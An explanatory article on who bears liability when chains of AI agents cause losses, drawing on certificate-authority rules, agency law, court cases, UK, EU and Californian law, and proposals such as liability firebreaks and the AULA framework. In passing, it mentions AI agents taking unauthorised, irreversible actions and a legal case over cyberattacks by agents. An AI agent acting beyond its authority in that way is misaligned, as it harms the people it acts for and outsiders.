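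The rule gives a root CA a reason to choose its intermediates carefully, and it lets an injured person seek compensation from a company already on browsers' lists of trusted CAs. It would make CNNIC liable for the false certificates that MCS Holdings created with its intermediate certificate.

The root CA may be able to limit how much it has to pay. A CA promises relying parties that it had a procedure for checking applicants and followed it, not that every certificate is correct. Suppose a fraudster gets a false certificate for a bank, and a customer loses €10,000 on the fake site. If the CA followed the rules and the fraudster fooled it anyway, the CA may disclaim all liability beyond what its own published policy offers. If the CA broke the rules, it may still try to limit what it pays "by any appropriate means that the CA desires", as long as it states the limits in its policy. The Forum's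 separate guidelines for extended-validation certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, have barred CAs from capping their liability below $2,000 per relying party and certificate.

A CA must compensate browser makers for any claim or loss related to its certificates, whatever limits it sets for everyone else. The CA/Browser Forum makes exceptions for government CAs and for losses that the browser itself caused, for example by showing an expired certificate as trustworthy. Browser makers probably get better terms because they have more bargaining power. They can keep a CA out of their root stores, while a shopper relies on the CA's certificate without knowing that the CA has a policy.

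European law protects users somewhat more. Article 13 of the EU's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic signatures, website certificates and similar services, makes providers liable for damage they cause intentionally or negligently by failing in their duties under the regulation. The injured person normally has to prove fault, but "qualified" providers, which national authorities vet and supervise, are presumed at fault unless they prove otherwise. A provider is not liable for damage from uses beyond a stated limit if it told its customers about the limit in advance and third parties could recognise it.

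Nobody can say with confidence how often CAs have compensated relying parties, because the Forum's liability rules do not require CAs to publish claims or payments. It has probably been rare, because a victim would have to discover the false certificate, show that the CA had broken its procedures, prove that this caused the loss, and then accept a capped payment. Many of DigiNotar's victims may have lost privacy rather than money, a loss that is hard to value, and the company soon went bankrupt. The threat of removal from browsers has probably done more than the threat of lawsuits to make CAs careful.

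### When a human agent appoints another

In the law of agency, an agent is a person or company with authority to change the legal position of another, the principal, for example by signing a contract. Traditionally, an agent may not delegate this authority unless the principal has agreed, expressly or by implication. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, explain that the rule protects the principal's choice of whose judgement to rely on. It does not cover purely mechanical acts, such as delivering a document, since these involve no judgement.

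Under section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has actual authority to do so, or if the principal's words or actions make it appear to outsiders to have that authority. The agent is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. For example, if a homeowner hires an estate agency and the agency appoints a second firm to show the house, the homeowner can hold the agency responsible if the second firm leaves the door unlocked.

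By contrast, an office manager who hires a receptionist for the company is not personally liable for the receptionist's mistakes. Both of them work for the company, so the company is liable for the mistakes either one makes at work.

A principal may also be liable to outsiders for acts it did not authorise. Suppose a restaurant's buyer has ordered fish from the same supplier every week for years. The restaurant dismisses the buyer but forgets to tell the supplier, and the buyer places one more order. The supplier can usually hold the restaurant to that order, because the restaurant's conduct gave the supplier reason to believe the buyer still had authority. Lawyers call this apparent or ostensible authority. The rule seems fair, because the restaurant could easily have told the supplier about the dismissal, while the supplier had no reason to ask.

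When the traveller revokes the personal agent's permission, the news may take an hour to reach the airline's booking system. By analogy with the restaurant, a ticket sold during that hour may still bind the traveller. The answer could change if the airline could have checked the permission quickly but did not. A fish supplier does not expect to verify every order, but an airline that skips a one-second check before taking €1,400 has a weaker claim that it reasonably relied on the old permission.

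Apparent authority has to come from the principal. An agent cannot create it merely by claiming it, so it would not be enough for the personal agent to tell another agent that "the traveller has approved this". A token signed by the traveller might be enough, since it is the traveller's own statement. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether a credential could create apparent authority, including when it misstates the limits the principal intended.

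### Only people and companies can owe money

The rules for subagents do not apply directly to AI agents, because AI agents are not legal persons. They cannot own money, sign contracts in their own right or be sued. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website's chatbot was effectively a separate legal entity, responsible for its own false statements to a customer. A Canadian tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible.

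A company is therefore liable for harm caused by any of its agents, even when they delegate to one another. If the provider's personal agent had split the booking between an orchestrator and 50 sub-agents, the traveller's claim would still be against the provider alone. The orchestrator would not be liable for the sub-agents, because they all work for the same company, which makes it more like the office manager than the estate agency.

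Each link between companies in a delegation chain is a contract. In the flight example, the traveller has a contract with the provider, the provider presumably has one with the agency, and the agency has one with the airline. The ticket is also a contract between the traveller and the airline. The number of companies in a chain therefore matters more for liability than the number of agents. A chain of 30 agents may involve only two companies, fewer than a chain of three agents run by three companies in different countries.

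Even with so few companies, it may be unclear whether the agency is acting for the traveller, for the airline, or as an independent seller. Under the rule for subagents, the provider would be responsible for the agency's actions if the agency acted for the traveller, but probably not if it acted for the airline. A software supplier can also count as an agent. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court in 2024 refused to dismiss a claim that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent.

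Courts have also had to decide whether contracts made by machines are binding. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, but the court held that it had no right to do so. The trades were binding even though no human had planned them individually. Australian legislation similarly provides that a contract between automated systems is not invalid merely because nobody reviewed each step. The traveller therefore cannot get out of the ticket purchase just because software made it.

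Blycha and colleagues observe that the old rule against delegation does not govern an AI agent that creates another, because the law does not treat either as an agent. They think the reason for the rule may apply even more strongly to AI agents, since they can create sub-agents faster than any principal could review them. A company can instead write the rule into its contracts, for example by forbidding a supplier to subcontract the work without its consent.

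To get compensation, an injured person also has to find the company that owes it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose "identity binding", which ties an agent or its actions to a person or company, much as a number plate ties a car to its keeper. The identity need not be public, and a trusted intermediary could hold it in case of a legal claim. Identity binding would not settle who is liable, because the agent's user, a manager who reviewed its actions and their employer might share responsibility.

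### The law in December 2026

No major legal system has complete rules for chains of AI agents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argued that researchers had not analysed liability in this growing market enough. Since then, most new law and guidance has dealt with AI in general.

In England and Wales, the most useful guide is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts. It concludes that existing law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

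The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on AI harms treats contract as the "primary basis" for dividing liability along a supply chain, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). Without a relevant contract, the injured person usually has to rely on negligence, which requires proof of carelessness (Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). Businesses answer for false information from their chatbots, while developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms further down the chain that they could not foresee, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input.

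Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* points out that an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong, which means liable without having done anything wrong itself. A company cannot be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a person who can commit a wrong. If a clerk carelessly damages an outsider's property at work, the outsider can normally claim from the employer by proving the clerk's carelessness. If an AI agent causes the damage, the outsider needs another basis for the claim, such as the company's careless supervision. Some duties stay with a company whatever it uses to perform them, and it cannot shift these to the developer.

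European Union member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, even without proof of carelessness. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and a company cannot exclude this liability by contract. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts will consider, among other things, its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after its release.

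The directive would not help the traveller, though, because it does not cover purely financial losses such as a useless €1,400 ticket. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so the traveller might have a claim if the personal agent had deleted their family photos. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make carelessness involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

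California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others were at fault, so the law does not make them automatically liable. The provider could therefore argue that the agency was at fault, but could not use the personal agent's autonomy as a defence.

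Businesses still regard liability for AI agents' actions as uncertain. According to Blycha and colleagues, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it was unclear when an agent's actions could create binding obligations for its user. It also warned that it might face claims over agents that a customer had set up and supervised. Some banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts. One reason, according to a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, is that there was no agreed standard for who is liable when an agent goes wrong.

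### Making the deployer pay

One proposal would make the deployer, the company that puts an agent to work, pay for the harm the agent causes, even if the company was not careless. In the flight example, the provider would owe the traveller all €1,600.

This would make claims much simpler. The traveller knows which company supplied the personal agent and would not have to explain why a language model left out a few words. The provider also chose the model and the agency, and can spread the cost. If one booking in 10,000 went this badly wrong, compensation would average 16 cents per booking.

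The rule would also correct a bad incentive. Blycha and colleagues cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt's argument about agency law, which makes a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depend on how much control the principal has. An operator could therefore reduce its liability by controlling its AI agent less. Under the rule, the operator would have to pay regardless of its level of control, so it would no longer have this reason to reduce oversight.

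The main objection to holding the deployer strictly liable is that it may pay for faults it could not detect or prevent, such as a defect in another company's model. A large deployer can demand compensation from its suppliers, but a small one may have to accept their terms. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

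The word "deployer" also needs a careful definition. All three companies in the example deploy an agent, and a badly written law might count the traveller as a deployer too. The traveller would then bear the loss despite having chosen almost nothing about how the agent works. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "moral crumple zones", in which a person has no meaningful control over a chain of agents and serves mainly to absorb the blame. A sensible rule for consumers would treat the company that supplied the agent to them as the deployer.

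### Dividing the loss by fault

Many people would find it fairer to make each company pay according to its share of the blame. A careful company would then not subsidise a careless one, and each would have a reason to improve the part it controls. Kolt's related proposal is that courts and lawmakers consider which party could best have prevented the harm and which has the resources to put it right.

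The difficulty is that the evidence may not divide the loss. Suppose the cheapest economy ticket cost €180 and was also non-refundable.

- If the agency's agent had passed on the words about price, the traveller would have lost €180 instead of €1,600, a saving of €1,420.
- If the personal agent had passed on the condition about cancelling, the traveller would have got the fare back and lost only the €200 in charges, a saving of €1,400.

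The two savings add up to €2,820, much more than the actual loss, because either company could have prevented most of it alone. Even with perfect records, a court would have to use its judgement to divide the blame. Suppose it put 50% on the provider, 40% on the agency and 10% on the airline, whose agent could have asked before choosing business class. They would owe €800, €640 and €160.

Getting to that point would be expensive for a €1,600 claim, because the traveller would need records from three companies and probably an expert to interpret them. English courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant, so a claim against the agency might fail even if the agency was careless.

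Companies may argue that they could not have foreseen what a particular agent would do. Blycha and colleagues reply that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, and that well-known incidents have made unauthorised and irreversible actions by agents foreseeable. Their argument is convincing for mistaken purchases, since every provider of shopping agents must expect some. It is less clear that it holds for harms that arise when several agents interact in a new way. California's November 2026 case against OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents may show how courts judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate.

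### Passing the claim along the chain

Tomašev and colleagues propose that each delegator answer for its delegate. If A hires B, and B hires C, A has no contract with C, so it claims from B, which is liable even if C made the mistake. B can in turn claim from C under their own contract. This closely resembles the rule for human subagents and the rule that a root certificate authority answers for its intermediate authorities.

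With the shares from the last example, the traveller would claim €1,600 from the provider. The provider would claim €800 from the agency, for the agency's own fault and the airline's, and the agency would claim €160 from the airline. Each company would end up paying for its own share, as it would under a rule based on fault, but the traveller would have to deal only with the provider. Each company would claim only from a partner it had chosen, which would give it a reason to choose carefully.

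In practice, a company may not be able to pass its whole loss along the chain. If the agency's contract limits its liability to €500, the provider recovers €500 instead of €800 and bears the other €300. Each extra link also adds a possible dispute, perhaps under another country's law. For small losses, companies might do better to agree on fixed shares in advance or to let whoever suffers each loss bear it.

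### Leaving it to contracts and insurance

Companies could agree by contract how to divide the loss. They know their own systems and risks, so they may divide it more sensibly than a court would years later. Blycha and colleagues point out that companies can price and insure their shares if they agree on them in advance. For example, a payment company might accept the risk of fraud, while the agency accepts the risk of booking errors.

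This works well between companies of similar size. But a traveller can usually only accept the provider's terms or go without the service. If those terms limit compensation to €300, the traveller bears the remaining €1,300, unless consumer law invalidates the limit. CAs have similar freedom to limit what they owe relying parties, which has worked out poorly for those parties.

Insurance can fill some of the gap. A policy that covered booking errors above the first €100 would pay the traveller €1,500. The insurer would also have a reason to check each agent's record and charge more for agents that make more errors. But insurers need data on how often agents fail, which is scarce for new kinds of agent. Selling a separate policy to each customer also does little to spread the risk, because one faulty model update could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

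Tomašev and colleagues suggest that delegates also put up a deposit before they start work. The delegator can challenge the result within a fixed period by putting up a matching deposit, and a panel of people or AI agents decides the dispute if software cannot. The deposit remains available even if the company later runs out of money. The time limit is a weakness, because the traveller might not discover for weeks that the ticket is non-refundable. Under the proposal, a late discovery would still damage the delegate's reputation, but the deposit would no longer cover the ticket.

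A spending cap, like the €300 cap in the macaroon example, can limit the loss in advance. The payment protocol AP2 sets such caps in signed mandates. Tomašev and colleagues note that AP2 has no built-in way to hold a payment until somebody has checked the work, or to reverse it afterwards.

### If one company cannot pay

The rules differ most when a company in the chain is insolvent. In the table, an insolvent company pays nothing, and the fault shares are 50%, 40% and 10% as before. "Separate shares" means each company owes only its own part. "Joint liability" means the traveller can claim the full amount from any company at fault.

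| Rule | Who bears the loss if all can pay | Traveller's loss if the agency is insolvent | Traveller's loss if the provider is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays | Provider €1,600 | €0 | €1,600 |
| Each delegator answers for its delegate | Provider €800, agency €640, airline €160 | €0 | €1,600 |
| Fault, separate shares | Provider €800, agency €640, airline €160 | €640 | €800 |
| Fault, joint liability | Provider €800, agency €640, airline €160 | €0 | €0 |
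| Contract with a €300 limit | Provider €300, traveller €1,300 | €1,300 | €1,600 |

If each delegator is liable for its delegate and the agency becomes insolvent, the provider bears the full €1,600. It has no contract with the airline, and the €160 the airline owes the agency goes to the agency's other creditors. This seems acceptable, since the provider chose the agency and could have asked about its finances.

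Neither of the first two rules protects the traveller if the provider becomes insolvent. Joint liability solves this, but it can be hard on the company that still has money. If both the provider and the agency were insolvent, the airline would owe €1,600 despite bearing only a tenth of the blame. Large companies might then refuse to deal with agents from small ones. Requiring providers to carry insurance, as drivers must for harm to others, would protect the traveller without this effect.

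### Liability firebreaks

In a long chain, the company at the top may not want to answer for everyone below it. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain, fixed in advance by contract, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. In practice, an agent's acceptance means that the company behind it takes on the liability.

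Suppose the provider's contract puts a firebreak at the handover to the agency. If the provider accepts liability, the traveller has a claim for €1,600 however many agents the agency brings in. If it does not, the personal agent has to ask the traveller something like "The agency will choose and buy the ticket, and I can't guarantee that you can cancel it. Shall I go ahead?" The traveller can then refuse and lose nothing, or agree and knowingly take the risk.

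A firebreak is easy to understand and gives the provider a reason to investigate its partners, because the provider has to decide whether it trusts them enough to pay for their mistakes. It is also stronger than the CA rule is in practice, because "full" liability rules out a low cap.

The option to ask is the weak point, because a provider could avoid nearly all liability by asking the traveller to approve every handover, and most people would soon click "yes" without reading. Contracts or consumer law would have to limit this, for example by letting a provider shift the risk only if its request for approval includes the price, the conditions and what could go wrong. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, so the need for one would be greater for a non-refundable purchase than for a fare search.

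A firebreak also works only if the company that accepts liability can pay. If the agency had accepted liability instead of the provider and then gone bankrupt, its promise would have been worthless. Any company that accepts liability should therefore be required to have insurance or a deposit large enough to cover the losses.

### Contracts that software checks before each act

Blycha and colleagues published a more ambitious proposal in November 2026, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It would tie each agent to a legal person and make software check the relevant contracts before the agent acts. It has many parts, but four matter most for liability:

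- An independent registry records each agent and links it to the person or company responsible for it. If an agent creates a sub-agent, the registry adds the sub-agent under the same company.
- Contracts pair ordinary legal wording with a version that software can test.
- A checkpoint compares each proposed act with those contracts. It can allow the act, refuse it, ask a responsible person or forward the decision to another system.
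- A contract between two companies states how they will share losses, and can fix the amounts.

In the flight example, a contract between the provider and the agency could require every ticket to be refundable. The checkpoint would then block the business-class booking, and there would be no loss to share. Without that condition, the booking would go through, but the contract could still require the provider to pay the first €1,000 of any booking error and the agency to pay the rest. The provider would then owe €1,000 and the agency €600, and they wouldn't need to argue about whose agent dropped which words.

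A recorded mandate would also make it harder for a company to claim that it never expected its agent to act as it did, because the company's contract would state what the agent could do. Blycha and colleagues limit this argument to disputes between the company and those it has dealt with. A company cannot decide by contract what a court should expect it to have foreseen when it injures someone outside those dealings.

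The loss-sharing clause is probably the most useful part of AULA for liability, and companies can write one today without a registry or a checkpoint. The rest of AULA would make such clauses quicker to apply and easier to prove, but it requires many companies to register their agents and refuse to deal with unregistered ones. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that badly drafted contracts could do more harm than good, and that a determined company could still operate outside the system. They are running simulations to measure how much harm AULA prevents, but have not yet published results.

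AULA also does little for people who have signed none of the contracts. Suppose the agency's agent, while looking for a seat, had cancelled another passenger's booking by mistake. That passenger has no agreement with the provider or the agency, so a clause dividing the loss between those two gives the passenger no right to be paid. Blycha and colleagues say the UK taskforce left open how such contracts interact with the law of negligence, agency and vicarious liability when several AI agents are involved. They call this the most significant legal question their proposal leaves unresolved.
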